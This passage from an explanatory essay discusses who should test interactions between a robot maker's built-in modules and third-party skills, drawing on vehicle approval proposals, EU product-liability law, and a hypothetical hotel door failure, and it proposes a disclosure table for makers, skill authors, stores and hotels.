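Regulators are still working out how to divide responsibility. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals from 2025 and 2026 about vehicles that several companies build in stages, which resemble a robot with skills from other firms. A UN working group has also set up a subgroup to develop approvals for separate components. In another listed proposal, Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement when one authority certified a manufacturer's update process and another approved the vehicle. It proposed that a single authority do both. The United Kingdom objected that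 this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities. The same question would arise for robots if one assessor certified the maker's process and another certified the skill.

Liability law gives all the companies some reason to cooperate. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, is meant to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a skill's author can be liable alongside the robot's maker if the skill is defective and became part of the robot with the maker's consent. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the one in question. These rules help an injured guest, who can claim the full amount from any liable company, but they do not specify which company should have tested the doorway.

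The skill's author is as badly placed to take on this task as to write exceptions for other companies' modules. The robot's maker is the best candidate for interactions with built-in modules, because it knows how the planner and the protective stop behave and can change them. The store is the best candidate for interactions between downloaded skills, because it has a record of what each customer has installed. If neither accepts the task, it falls to the hotel, which knows the least about the software.

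A maker given this role could use safety tests to keep competitors' skills out of the store, or charge so much for testing that small authors give up. An independent laboratory could run the tests instead, as outside firms already do for complete machines. But it would still need the maker's cooperation, and somebody would have to pay for a new round of tests after every update to the planner. On balance, the maker seems the better choice for its own modules, provided it publishes its criteria and authors can appeal to an outside assessor.

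Whoever does the testing needs information from all four parties.

| Party | What it should disclose | What this would reveal in the door failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's maker | When built-in modules move or stop the robot by themselves; limits on weight, width and balance | The planner reverses after 10 seconds without progress, even during a protective stop |
| Skill's author | What the skill holds, carries or blocks; what it assumes about the robot's movement; how it responds to an interruption | The skill lets go of a door if the robot moves away from it |
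| Store | Which skills and versions run together; failed tests; reports from other customers | Other hotels have reported doors closing early |
| Hotel | The building, the guests and any incidents | The doors have springs |

None of this requires anyone to publish source code or training data. The maker's entry and the author's entry are one sentence each, and an engineer who read them together would have good reason to test the robot in a doorway. An author could still hide a weakness or fail to recognise it, so a store should treat these statements as a guide to testing, not proof. It should also ask for them again with each update, because a planner that waits 10 seconds today may wait 5 after the next update.
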